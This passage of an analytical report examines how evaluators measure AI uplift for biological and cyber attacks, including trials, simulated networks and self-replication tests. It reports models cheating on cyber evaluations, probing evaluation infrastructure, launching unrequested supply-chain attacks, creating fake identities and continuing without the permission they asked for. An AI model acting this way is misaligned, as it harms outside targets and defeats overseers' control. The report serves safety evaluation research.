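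Refusals also slowed participants down. Half of the people with AI access got at least one, and 40% of those had to follow up three or more times. The laboratory trial, by contrast, ran with the safety classifiers switched off.

Novices gained most on the first questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning the AI gave them some mixture of basic skill and motivation to carry on. This could matter even if few of them finish, because expected harm depends partly on the number of attempts, which rises when more beginners persist.

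Among participants who completed a challenge, novices were also 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants were 1.4 times faster, though neither figure was statistically significant. If AI helped some weaker participants finish challenges they would otherwise have given up on, their slower times would make the speed-up look smaller than it was.

### Help from systems that cannot do laboratory work

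AISI found a much larger effect on a written task. People with AI were almost five times as likely as people without it to write a feasible protocol for recovering a virus from genetic material. That ratio could mean a rise from about 2% to 10% or from about 15% to 75%, so the risk estimate depends heavily on the baseline.

This is real help from systems that could not have done the laboratory work, so their autonomous success rate on the whole job was zero, as in the five-step example. But the AI may hardly have needed the person for the written part. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, AISI reported in December 2025 that major models could reliably generate protocols for making viruses and bacteria from genetic fragments. The same result can therefore show large uplift from a system that cannot do the job, if the job includes the laboratory work, or a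 person passing on what the system wrote, if it does not.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory, tested laboratory work directly. Ten employees with no laboratory experience attempted a common three-day procedure with bacteria, five with the internet and OpenAI's o1 model and five with the internet alone. Three of the five with AI finished on their first attempt, compared with one of the five without. If the AI made no difference, a gap at least this large in the AI group's favour would still occur by chance about a quarter of the time.

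The AI group's total rose to four with a second attempt. The paper reports a total of three for the control group, although the successes it lists add up to two. Experts helped participants who were stuck, so the totals do not measure what novices could do without that help.

The Los Alamos researchers concluded that a good test task is one that almost nobody can complete without AI, since a task most people can do anyway leaves little room for uplift. But if few people succeed even with AI, the effect is hard to measure. The Massachusetts trial had only nine successes among 153 people and could not detect even a fairly large effect. The Los Alamos researchers also recommend dividing a task into segments that people can start even if they failed the previous one. Every segment then gets a full set of attempts, which reduces the problem and lets researchers see where the AI helps.

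### Poor advice or poor use

By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. Yet such models did little for novices in the laboratory, and a common explanation is that novices lack tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people acquire by doing the work. Both groups in the laboratory trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because it shows the work being done. But 55% of the novices without AI succeeded at cell culture, which the researchers had expected to be hard because it requires tacit knowledge. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that biosecurity professionals rely too much on lab inexperience as a safeguard, because the simplest route to misuse needs only basic skills.

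One of the trial's authors points instead to how people used the AI. Writing for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, he notes that a trial measures the combination of a model's maximum capability and the participants' ability to use it. Many people may be slow to learn what an AI can do for them, and 40% of those in the AI group never uploaded an image. If unpractised use was the main problem, the models could have given the novices more help than they got, and the trial understates what the AI could do by itself. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) supports this, since novices with AI scored below the models alone on many of its written benchmarks.

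In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) attribute more of the low uplift to the models. For this analysis by RAND and the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, they examined the participants' transcripts and found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice. This agrees with Hong and colleagues' molecular cloning results, in which people with AI submitted their first requests for materials sooner but were no more likely to request the right ones. Joe Torres, another author of the trial, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". If bad advice was the main problem, the same models working alone would probably have made many of the same mistakes, so the low uplift is evidence about the AI as well as its users.

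The trial offers weak evidence against the simplest version of the user-skill explanation. In cell culture, neither heavier use of the AI nor more image uploads predicted success, but the intervals are wide, and people who were struggling may have asked more questions, which would hide a benefit. It is also not clear that images would help. When the Los Alamos team first tried a version of ChatGPT with video and audio, volunteers found it distracting and mostly used text instead. Its instructions also included pressing a red button that the equipment did not have.

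The two explanations are hard to separate because an AI's answer depends on the question. Experts write benchmark questions in precise terms and include the relevant facts. A novice may leave out an important detail, get a wrong answer, and lack the knowledge to notice. Wrong answers in a transcript may therefore reflect the user's weakness as well as the model's. Researchers could test this by asking experts to put the same problems to the same models. Whether the experts got good answers would show whether the main obstacle was the novices' questions or the models.

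The answer also affects how long a low result stays valid. Uplift could rise with practice alone if users were the obstacle, or with better models if the models were. Rodriguez and colleagues found that advice had become more accurate by 2026. Either way, the result is a poor guide to what novices could do with current systems.

### Novices or experts

There is also disagreement about whether novices are the right people to test. Experts know what to ask and can recognise a bad answer, so they should benefit from a model before novices can. On this view, a trial that finds large uplift among novices is a late warning, because experts may have been gaining from similar models for some time. Some past attackers also had scientific training. Members with graduate degrees led the biological weapons programme of the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo, and the FBI attributed the 2001 anthrax letters to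 a biodefence researcher.

The main argument for studying novices is that there are many more of them. Suppose one person in a million would try to kill on a massive scale if they could. A country of 300 million would contain about 300 such people, but its 200,000 biology PhDs would include only 0.2 on average. AI would have to add 1,500 times as much harm per would-be attacker among the PhDs for the two groups to add equally to expected harm. That ratio falls if experts are more likely than average to have the motive, or if a group with a motive can recruit them. Since we don't know how often either is true, the calculation supports testing novices but does not justify leaving experts out.

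In the RAND trial, novices gained more than experienced participants on the easiest chain, in line with other studies in which AI narrowed gaps in skill. Experienced people could gain more in laboratory work, because novices are slower to notice bad advice there, so the trial doesn't settle which group benefits more.

Expert trials are harder to run because experts are scarce and expensive, and differ so much that two small groups may be unequal before the trial begins. A crossover design avoids some of these problems by comparing each expert with themselves. Each expert does two similar tasks, one with AI and one without, and half the experts start with the AI. But the tasks have to be equally hard, and experts who start with the AI may use what they learned from it in the second task, which would shrink the measured uplift.

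There is also no established protocol for judging whether a team doing new research has succeeded. The METR post still recommends piloting expert studies now, because some of the most serious threats involve AI helping expert teams design novel weapons.

A trial with experts could also reveal more about what the AI can do. Experts are better at getting good advice from a model and rejecting bad advice, so if they gained nothing, poor use would be a less convincing explanation for the result. The task would have to be one they could not easily complete without the AI, or researchers would need to measure speed or quality instead of completion.

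### Models that change during a trial

*RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) groups the difficulties described by the 16 practitioners interviewed into nine kinds and rates each by how specific it is to language models, not by how much damage it does. Only one difficulty, that the model can change during a study, got the highest rating. A drug does not normally change halfway through a trial. One interviewee who was preparing a cybersecurity study found that a model had begun to refuse more requests after an update and that the earlier version was no longer available.

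The models in the laboratory trial changed too. The AI group gained access to GPT-5 on day 28 of 39 and to Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35. Everyone in the group got each new model at the same time, so the comparison with the control group was still fair. But the 5.2% success rate describes a changing set of models over eight weeks rather than any one model. If an update reaches some participants before others, the results are harder to interpret even for the group as a whole.

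Developers could help by guaranteeing researchers a fixed version of a model for the length of a study, but the results would still become outdated. The laboratory trial, for example, ended in August 2025, and its results appeared the following February.

Several of the other difficulties affect what a low result can show:

- Researchers have to narrow the possible routes to an attack to make a study manageable, and finding no uplift on one route does not rule it out on the others.
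- People get better at using AI. One interviewee expected little uplift from a complete beginner but thought that six months of learning might change the outcome. A trial measures what people can do now, while a developer releasing a model also needs to know what they will be able to do with it later.
- Participants know whether they have the AI, and their expectations may affect how hard they try.
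- Control participants may use AI in secret. In the laboratory trial, four of the 76 people without AI access admitted to occasional use, though leaving them out did not change the conclusions.

The choice of baseline can also hide a slow build-up, which one interviewee called a "boiling frog" problem. Suppose each year's model raises people's success rate by 5 percentage points over the previous model. A developer that always compares its new model with last year's will report an uplift of 5 points every time, even after five years, when people's success rate is 25 points higher than it would be with no AI.

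Paskov and colleagues saw little of how developers run their own trials, because only one of the 16 interviewees worked at an AI company and several of the studies they discussed will probably never be published. Another interviewee complained that the documents developers publish with a model often don't make clear whether participants had a day or a week for the task.

These trials are also slow. Developers typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release, but the laboratory trial took four people more than a year of dedicated work, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. Money is less of a constraint than time, since the trial's $1.9 million cost was comparable to that of building a leading biology benchmark. The METR post proposes running in-depth trials about twice a year and using them to check whether the quicker benchmark tests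 can be trusted in between.

The proposal assumes that developers can correct a release if a later trial shows unexpected uplift. To do so, they would need safeguards that already work. These take months to build, so the post urges developers to start before a trial shows a need for them. Developers also have to control access to the model. They can tighten the safeguards on a model that runs on their own servers, but they cannot recall one whose weights people have already downloaded.

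## Tests of what an AI system does on its own

Testing an AI alone avoids the delays of a trial with people. The evaluator gives the system a goal and some tools (usually a computer that it operates by typing commands), and leaves it to work without help until it finishes or uses up its computing budget. The evaluator chooses the budget and the scoring rule beforehand, and both choices can change the result a great deal.

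Evaluators usually count the budget in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. AISI, working with the security company Irregular, found that recent models can make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than is typical in the field, and that they solve some previously unsolved tasks with these larger budgets. A model that fails a task on a small budget may just have run out of tokens.

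The scoring rule matters because the same system can succeed in one run and fail in the next. If it succeeds with probability p in each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one success in k runs is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

A system that succeeds in 30% of its runs scores 30% if evaluators count a single attempt and about 97% if they count the best of ten. The higher figure is more relevant if the attacker can easily retry, and the lower one if the first failure would expose the attacker.

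A pass doesn't show how the system succeeded. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* notes that models with similar pass rates may differ in how often they take disruptive actions or misreport their progress. Some passes also come from cheating. AISI's list of published work includes a July 2026 finding of cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* describes a model that tried to get into the evaluation infrastructure, setting off a security alert, after AISI accidentally gave it an impossible challenge. Evaluators therefore have to read the records of successful runs as well as failed ones.

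### Simulated company networks

Capture-the-flag challenges mostly test one skill at a time, but a real attack requires many steps in sequence. To test whole attacks, AISI built two cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. "The Last Ones" is a 32-step attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines, and "Cooling Tower" is a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. The AI starts with access to the network and has to work out the steps itself.

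AISI's paper *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Newer models got further on the same token budget, and every model tested with a larger budget tended to get further too. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. An operator needs no skill and little money to get this gain, since a 100-million-token run with Claude Opus 4.6 cost roughly $85. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported the first complete run of the corporate network, in April 2026, and AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added more results in May.

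| Model | Tokens per run | Average steps (of 32) | Runs completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10 million | 1.7 | none |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 million | 9.8 | none |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | up to 100 million | 16 | none |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April) | up to 100 million | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (May, newer version) | up to 100 million | – | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | up to 100 million | – | 3 of 10 |

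The most recent models in the paper completed an average of 1.2 to 1.4 of the 7 steps on the industrial system. Mythos Preview failed to complete all 7 steps in April, but the newer version completed them in 3 of 10 attempts in May.

The long-term rise is much too large to be chance, but small differences between neighbouring models could be. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good at the corporate network, the newer one would still come out at least this far ahead by chance nearly one time in five. For GPT-5.5, Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported 2 completed runs out of 10, while AISI's later post reported 3 out of 10.

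Both ranges are also easier to attack than a real company's network, because they have no active defenders and a model isn't penalized for actions that would trigger security alerts. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks after someone had gained access to them. A 60% success rate on the range doesn't estimate how often the model would succeed against a company with a security team.

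### A network with no planted way in

According to Epoch AI, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol could both consistently take over AISI's simulated corporate network by August 2026. By then, AISI had begun building harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted route for an attacker to find. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the range took five months to build and that AISI predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it.

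The prediction was wrong. AISI published results on 1 December in which GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in all 12 of its runs, GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 of its completed runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time (Mathur, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*). With 12 successes in 12 runs, we can be 95% confident that GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate under those conditions is above about 78%. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 (Help Net Security, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, 2026).

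Leaving out a planted route made the test more realistic but also made failure harder to interpret. If every model had failed, AISI could not have told whether the models were too weak or the network had no way in. The Astra runs showed that a way in existed, so GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are evidence about its limits, at least with the tools and budget it had.

Some of the conditions favoured the models. A configuration error gave them more access to internal systems than AISI had intended. The network had automated protection but no human or AI team responding to the attack, and AISI had turned off one standard Windows defence for technical reasons. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned that the result does not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation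 or evade a capable security team. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the company's own tests of the model produced no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. The two results need not conflict, because "hardened" has no standard meaning.

AISI noted that better supporting software, a bigger budget or a person steering the agent could also improve the results. It called the results "a floor, not a ceiling", as quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

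AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker, but part of the answer follows from the delegation inequality. A novice who could reproduce AISI's set-up would do about as well as the model did, simply by giving it the objective. They would need a version of the model without its safeguards and a foothold in the target network. On a network like this one, an attacker is therefore limited mostly by access to the model and the target, and much less by skill.

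Access to the model may not remain an obstacle for long. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found in July that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, performed like leading closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. The NCSC expects open models to match Astra's cyber capabilities during 2027. Users can strip the safeguards from open models, and developers can't cut off their access.

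### Measuring autonomy in expert hours

AISI also expresses autonomous capability as a length of time. A model's 80% time horizon is how long a human expert would need for tasks that the model completes 80% of the time. AISI estimates it from success rates on short, self-contained hacking tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had a horizon of 16 minutes with 2.5 million tokens per task.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that this horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate had fallen to 4.7 months, which implies almost sixfold growth in a year rather than 2.8-fold. Leaving out any single model kept the February estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends.

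However, time horizons are much better for showing a trend than for setting a bound. Only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. A model that passes the hardest tasks available could be slightly or vastly better than they require, so its score doesn't give a useful upper bound on its ability. AISI could get lower scores only by keeping the token limit tight. Without that limit, success rates were too high for it to calculate a horizon.

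The human times used for comparison are also rough. AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the others. Its estimate of the human time needed for the 32-step corporate network rose from 14 hours to 20 between publications. Models also fail at some tasks that people find quick, yet easily complete others that people find hard, so a horizon of "16 minutes" doesn't mean that a model can do everything an expert can do in 16 minutes.

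### Copying itself to other computers

An AI system that could copy itself onto computers outside its developer's control would be hard to shut down, so evaluators test whether systems can do this. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that models' success rates on AISI's tests of this ability rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years. AISI still judged that models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, partly because they struggled to get and keep access to new computing resources. It had also seen no evidence of models spontaneously trying to replicate.

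A model can have a high average on separate tasks and still fail at the whole job. If it succeeds 75% of the time at four necessary tasks and never at a fifth, it averages 60% but can't replicate at all. Improving to 75% on the fifth task would raise its average by only 15 points, but the model could then replicate about a quarter of the time (0.75⁵). AISI describes its replication tasks as simplified, which is another reason not to read 60% as the chance of a real escape.

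AISI published its judgment in December 2025, when no model had completed the simulated corporate network. A year later, two models had solved a much harder one. Breaking into a network is one way to get computing resources, so the old judgment only weakly supports an inability argument about current models. However, taking over a simulated network for a day is a different task from keeping a copy running on machines whose owners are trying to remove it.

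### Work that needs hands

An AI can carry out a whole cyberattack through a computer, but biological work takes place in a laboratory. Many assessments assume that an AI would need a skilled accomplice to do the physical work there. Two lines of research test parts of that assumption.

RAND has tested models on designing DNA for a benchtop synthesiser, a machine that makes physical DNA from a digital sequence. It used harmless or partial targets so that the test would not create a danger. Such a test covers the step from digital design to physical DNA, where a novice might otherwise need a specialist. It doesn't cover turning DNA into a working virus, which requires cell culture and other skills that many participants in the Massachusetts laboratory trial lacked. Success on a harmless target is good evidence that a model can follow the general procedure, but a dangerous target may be longer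 or more difficult, and the model may refuse to work on it.

OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks automated more of the experimental cycle by connecting GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory. The model proposed experiments, robots ran them, and the model used the results to plan the next round. After about 36,000 experiments, the companies reported a 40% cut in the cost of producing a test protein. People still handled the materials the robots used.

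The work suited automation unusually well because it used no living cells and every experiment produced a number that the model could try to improve. Growing a virus requires keeping cells healthy for days or weeks and noticing when something has gone wrong, and success at mixing reagents is weak evidence that a system can do either. The Ginkgo experiments therefore weaken the assumption considerably for routine liquid handling, but much less for long procedures with living material.

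Partial automation could still have a large effect. In the five-step example, the AI completed all four non-physical steps about 66% of the time. If it could hire a robotic laboratory that succeeded at the physical step half the time, its success rate when working alone would rise from zero to about 33%, even though the model had not improved.

Automated laboratories also change what the accomplice has to contribute. An attacker who rents robots needs less laboratory skill, but does need money, an account and a company that accepts the order. Whether the AI can act alone then depends partly on how carefully the company checks its customers and their orders. A test of the model can't show whether those checks are strong, and the company can change them without telling the model's developer. People without AI could rent the same robots, so the baseline of harm possible without any uplift would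 rise too.

### Doing it unasked

The cyber ranges show what a system can do when an evaluator tells it to attack, but not its propensity to attack without being told.

In simulations that AISI reported in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (attacks that reach a victim through software the victim relies on) more often than earlier OpenAI models. Nobody had asked for the attacks, and the targets were outside the assignment. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), an article in The Next Web, reports that a pre-release version of Astra, with OpenAI's cyber filters off, completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

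The difference is not purely one of propensity, because a completed attack requires both an attempt and the skill to finish it:

P(completed attack) = P(attempt) × P(success, given an attempt).

If Astra succeeded in 80% of its attempts and Sol in only 20%, for instance, the reported rates would imply nearly equal shares of runs with attempts, about 37% and 32%. AISI says Astra engaged in attack activity more frequently, which suggests that attempts rose as well, but the size of that rise can't be determined from completion rates alone. Evaluators should count attempts to measure propensity, though completed attacks matter more for estimating expected harm.

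OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, however, reports that in the company's own tests, Astra was less prone overall to break security and safety rules than GPT-5.6 Sol. Both findings may be right, since a model can break fewer rules on average and still break one of them more often. The lower average is not very reassuring if that one rule prohibits attacks on outsiders. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* adds that Astra created fake identities in independent tests, and sometimes asked for permission and continued without getting it. Requiring agents to ask before acting offers little protection if they act without approval.

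The 29.2% rate applies to AISI's simulated situations, not everyday use, where similar opportunities may be much rarer. But simulation does not fully explain the behaviour. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol took actions against real people and organisations during AISI's cyber tests in July.

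### Using AI-alone scores to rule out uplift

Tests of an AI system alone are quicker than trials with people, and SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* argues that a low score on them can sometimes rule out uplift. It ranks such tests as stronger evidence about biological risk than theoretical arguments but weaker than large laboratory trials, much as test-tube studies rank between theory and clinical trials in drug development.

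According to SecureBio's figures, a benchmark costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars to develop, while a large enough trial costs millions. The METR post discussed earlier put the cost of a leading biology benchmark much closer to that of the trial, so the best benchmarks may not be much cheaper to develop. The savings from repeated use are more certain, because evaluators can run a finished benchmark on every new model before release.

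SecureBio also argues that benchmarks can rule out capabilities. If a model clearly lacks certain knowledge even after testers have tried hard to elicit its best performance, we can be more confident that it poses no corresponding risk. SecureBio cautions that such a result is only as reliable as the elicitation.

Whether such a result also excludes uplift depends on what the benchmark scores. The five-step example extends to any number of steps n. If hᵢ is the person's success rate at step i and aᵢ the AI's, then

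h = h₁ × h₂ × … × hₙ

t = max(h₁, a₁) × max(h₂, a₂) × … × max(hₙ, aₙ).

If the AI is no better than the person at any step, t equals h and uplift is zero. If it is better at even one step, uplift is positive, unless some step is impossible for both. Evaluators who want to rule out uplift therefore need to score the AI on each step and compare those scores with the abilities of the people they are worried about. An end-to-end score gives them only a₁ × a₂ × … × aₙ, which is zero if there is any step the AI cannot do.

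Mythos Preview failed to complete Cooling Tower in April after getting stuck on ordinary IT sections of the range. AISI cautioned that this did not necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking industrial systems. A person able to get past those sections might have found it very useful afterwards. AISI similarly noted that the record doesn't show whether open-weight models stall on the corporate network because they lack the skill for the next step or because they can't sustain a long plan. If planning is the weakness, a person could do the planning and give the model one step at a time. Evaluators could start the model at several points along the attack, so that one obstacle doesn't keep them from measuring what it can do in later steps.

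Even testing the AI alone on every step of an attack would miss steps that only a human and an AI can solve together. It would also miss any increase in the number of attacks from an AI that is merely faster or cheaper than a human.

Question-and-answer benchmarks test smaller pieces of a task, but answering a question correctly isn't the same as completing a step. AISI reports that leading models score far above PhD-level experts, who average 38%, on its biology questions. Yet novices in the laboratory trial gained little from models of similar strength, so a high score can't establish large uplift.

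A low score is more informative. A model that cannot answer a clear question about a procedure is unlikely to guide a beginner through it, and SecureBio's argument is strongest here. But the argument now applies mainly to smaller and older models, because the leading ones no longer get low scores on many of these questions. The screen can therefore rarely rule out that the models developers worry about most could guide a beginner.

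SecureBio's proposed remedy is to connect the two kinds of evidence. Researchers would use the transcripts of a laboratory trial to find where the AI's advice helped or failed, then write benchmark tasks that test the same points. For example, if a model had failed to help participants avoid a common mistake, evaluators could check whether its successor did better without running another trial. A few good trials could then support frequent monitoring of new models. But so far SecureBio counts only the Massachusetts trial as large enough, and its nine total successes are too few to show how much uplift changes when a benchmark score rises.

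## Comparisons of people, assisted people and AI alone on the same tasks

Predicting uplift from benchmark scores would be easier if researchers had measured both on the same tasks. Doing so requires the success rates of people alone (h), people with the AI (t) and the AI alone (a). Few studies report all three, and those that do seldom give each group the same materials, time and instructions.

### Novices and models on written biology tasks

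In February 2026, SecureBio and the data company Scale AI published *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, which comes closest to a full comparison. The researchers took questions and coding problems from eight biology benchmarks, none involving laboratory work, and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

The study had two groups of novices. Ten people from fields such as English and psychology answered the written questions over two months, switching between tasks with AI and tasks with only the internet. Another 47 people with technical backgrounds and programming experience did the coding problems, typically one each, with or without AI. Participants with AI could choose among several models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.

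Access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, a ratio of about 3.5. The paper describes them as 4.16 times more accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but these figures are ratios of odds (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure). From a 5% baseline, the interval corresponds to an accuracy with AI of about 12% to 27%, or an uplift of 7 to 22 percentage points. The study therefore rules out zero uplift on tasks of this kind. Neither the Massachusetts laboratory trial nor RAND's hacking trial could rule it out for its main outcome.

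One benchmark of practical problem-solving with human pathogens has scores for every group. Novices with only the internet scored 10.4%, and experts with only the internet scored 31.0%. The models alone averaged 41.1%, and novices with AI scored 41.3%. Uplift for novices was about 31 points. Their scores with AI nearly matched those of the models alone, as one would expect if the novices had mostly passed on the models' answers.

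On other benchmarks, t and a were further apart.

| Benchmark | Novices with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| Human pathogens | 41.3% | 41.1% (average model) |
| Molecular biology | 25.3% | 49.2% |
| LAB-Bench (practical biology research) | 42.2% | 60.5% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 27.8% | 21.1% (best model) |

On the molecular biology test, novices with AI scored 25%, about half the 49% that the AI scored alone. Applying the delegation inequality to the novices' score would have wrongly capped the AI's own score at 25%.

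Hindsight may explain part of that gap. The paper mostly compares participants with whichever model turned out to be best on a benchmark, and participants could not know in advance which model that would be. A novice who picked a model at random and copied its answers would have matched only the models' average.

Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, was the main exception. The researchers suggest that going back and forth with a model helps more on open-ended questions. But they used only 18 questions from this exam and stopped collecting data early because a few participants had found questions posted in full online. Even if someone with AI had attempted all 18, a score of 28% would have a 95% interval from about 10% to 53%, which includes the best model's 21%.

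The groups also worked under different conditions:

- On the multiple-choice tests, the models answered from a single prompt, while novices had up to 90 minutes per question and could consult several models. This should have favoured the novices, which makes their lower scores more striking.
- Experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. Novices with AI beat them on three of the four benchmarks with expert scores, but might not have done so with equal time.
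- On a long virology design task, participants received the key published paper, while the models had to find it themselves. Two of the four models refused most or all of the prompts, and the researchers scored each refusal as zero.
- The participants' instructions for the last part of that task left out a section worth three of the ten marking criteria, so the researchers marked people and models on different criteria.

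Novices with AI scored 53% on the virology task and novices without it scored 58%, a difference that chance could easily explain. Scale AI writes in its summary of the study that supplying the paper probably reduced the benefit of AI. If so, the result is weak evidence about uplift for someone who has to find the paper first.

Participants could delegate to the models, and many did at least some of the time. According to an AI model's classification of their notes, about 80% had asked a model directly for an answer, but 83% had checked a model's output and about half had been unsure which model to trust. Participants who deferred more to the models tended to score better.

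Checking helps people who can recognise a mistake, and these novices often couldn't. When participants with AI said they were 100% confident, they were right only about 45% of the time. They also had little financial reason to get more out of the models, since most people doing the written tasks earned an hourly wage with no bonus for correct answers. A motivated attacker might get closer to the score the models achieved alone.

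Almost 90% of the participants with AI did not mention any difficulty with safeguards in their notes. This suggests that refusals were not the main reason for the gap between t and a, although it is weaker evidence than a count of refusals because people do not write down every obstacle.

Scale AI concludes that risk depends heavily on how people use models, as well as on the models' capability. This is true of the average novice, but for the users who get the most out of a model, a is a better guide than the average t.

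### RAND's challenges with an agent

The contrast between RAND's two cybersecurity studies is much larger. In Aguirre and colleagues' trial, almost nobody finished the harder attack chains, even with a chatbot and eight hours. Sperisen and colleagues gave the same challenges to Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 running in Claude Code, an Anthropic tool that lets a model run commands on a computer. The agents solved every challenge, each in under an hour, and total model usage cost less than $20.

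It would be easy to conclude that the people in the trial had been holding the AI back. But three things changed between the studies:

- **The models.** The trial used models available in August 2025, and the re-run used models available in April 2026.
- **The tools.** Trial participants had chatbots that could only advise them, while the agents could run commands and react to the results.
- **The human role.** Trial participants were trying to solve the challenges themselves, while the people overseeing the agents did little more than deal with hung processes.

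Any of these changes could have raised the success rate, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the human. If the trial's original models are still available, running them as agents on the same challenges would separate the effect of the tools from that of the newer models. A full set would cost less than $20.

The re-run is still evidence about both autonomous capability and uplift. The human contributed so little that the re-run measures *a* almost directly, and *a* was close to 100% on these challenges. By the delegation inequality, a novice who can install Claude Code and give it plain instructions should succeed about as often as the agent, so *t* should also be close to 100%. On the harder chains, *h* was near zero, so nearly all of that success would be uplift.

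Sperisen and colleagues likewise conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code could now solve these challenges, and that novices probably can already exploit many unpatched systems or will be able to very soon. They acknowledge that installing and running the tool may still put off some non-technical users, but they expect this barrier to fall quickly, partly because chatbots can help.

The uplift is still an inference, because the re-run did not test novices. A novice might not notice that a process had hung, might interrupt an agent that was making slow progress, or might do worse than the agent alone by trying to help it. But the agents needed so little help that these problems would have to be severe to bring t back down to the level of the original trial.

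The agents' successes also may not have been fully independent. In one case, a model saved time and money by using progress that a different model had already made on the target. RAND treats this as a threat in its own right, since attackers could build on one another's unfinished break-ins. For measuring a, the problem is that the second model's success was not entirely its own. Evaluators can avoid this by restoring the target to its original state before every run.

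RAND also cautions that these challenges, like AISI's first cyber ranges, have no active defenders, and that they leave out any help AI gives to defence.

### The same models as chatbots and as agents

Tang and colleagues came closer to isolating the human role, because people and agents in their study used the same models. They ran a 24-hour competition on a university campus with 17 newly written challenges, which the models could not have seen in training. Of the 95 competitors, 41 joined the study and received a chat assistant with three Claude models.

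The researchers also gave the challenges to four agents, each running on each of the three models. This is how many of the 17 challenges each combination solved:

| Agent | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.1 | Haiku 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proprietary security agent | 12 | 10 | 3 |
| Claude Code | 11 | 8 | 3 |
| NYU agent | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Cybench agent | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The best combination earned 4,900 of the 7,700 available points, enough for second place on the human scoreboard. It ran for about four hours and cost roughly $95 in model usage. The agents had up to three attempts at each challenge, with a larger budget each time, so these scores are closer to a best-of-three rate than to a single-attempt success rate.

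Opus 4.1, one of the models in the original RAND trial, solved 8 of these 17 challenges in Claude Code without human help. RAND used different challenges, so the scores are not directly comparable. But the result suggests that some of the capability RAND found in 2026 already existed in the 2025 models, and that trial participants with only a chatbot had no good way to use it.

The table also shows how much a depends on the agent. With Sonnet 4.5, the agents each solved from 3 to 12 challenges. The two best agents could install tools and type commands freely, while the other two relied on custom commands or a fixed set of tools.

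Tang and colleagues' chat logs help explain why most human teams did worse than the best agents. Before the competition, 80% of participants expected to work with the AI by trial and error. In practice, the most common approach was to give the assistant the whole challenge with an instruction such as "solve this".

Participants mostly delegated to an assistant that needed them to carry out its suggestions. After the assistant proposed a command or code, users typically came back with the output 23 seconds later, and they almost never rejected a suggestion. The person who wrote the challenges reviewed some of the logs and thought users were in effect acting as an interface between the AI and the computer. Users often left out context the AI needed, which an agent could have collected itself.

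Participants with more AI experience succeeded in 62% of their episodes of work with the assistant, compared with 27% for those with little or none. Some of the least successful teams repeatedly asked for a complete solution in the same conversation without adding anything new, which worked only about 13% of the time. The experienced users may have differed in other ways, such as security knowledge, so the figures do not measure how much a novice would gain from training.

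The competition provides no estimate of uplift because it had no comparable group without AI. One participant with no security background solved several challenges and reported that they could not have done so without the assistant. If the report is accurate, this is an example of uplift, but one case is not enough to estimate an average.

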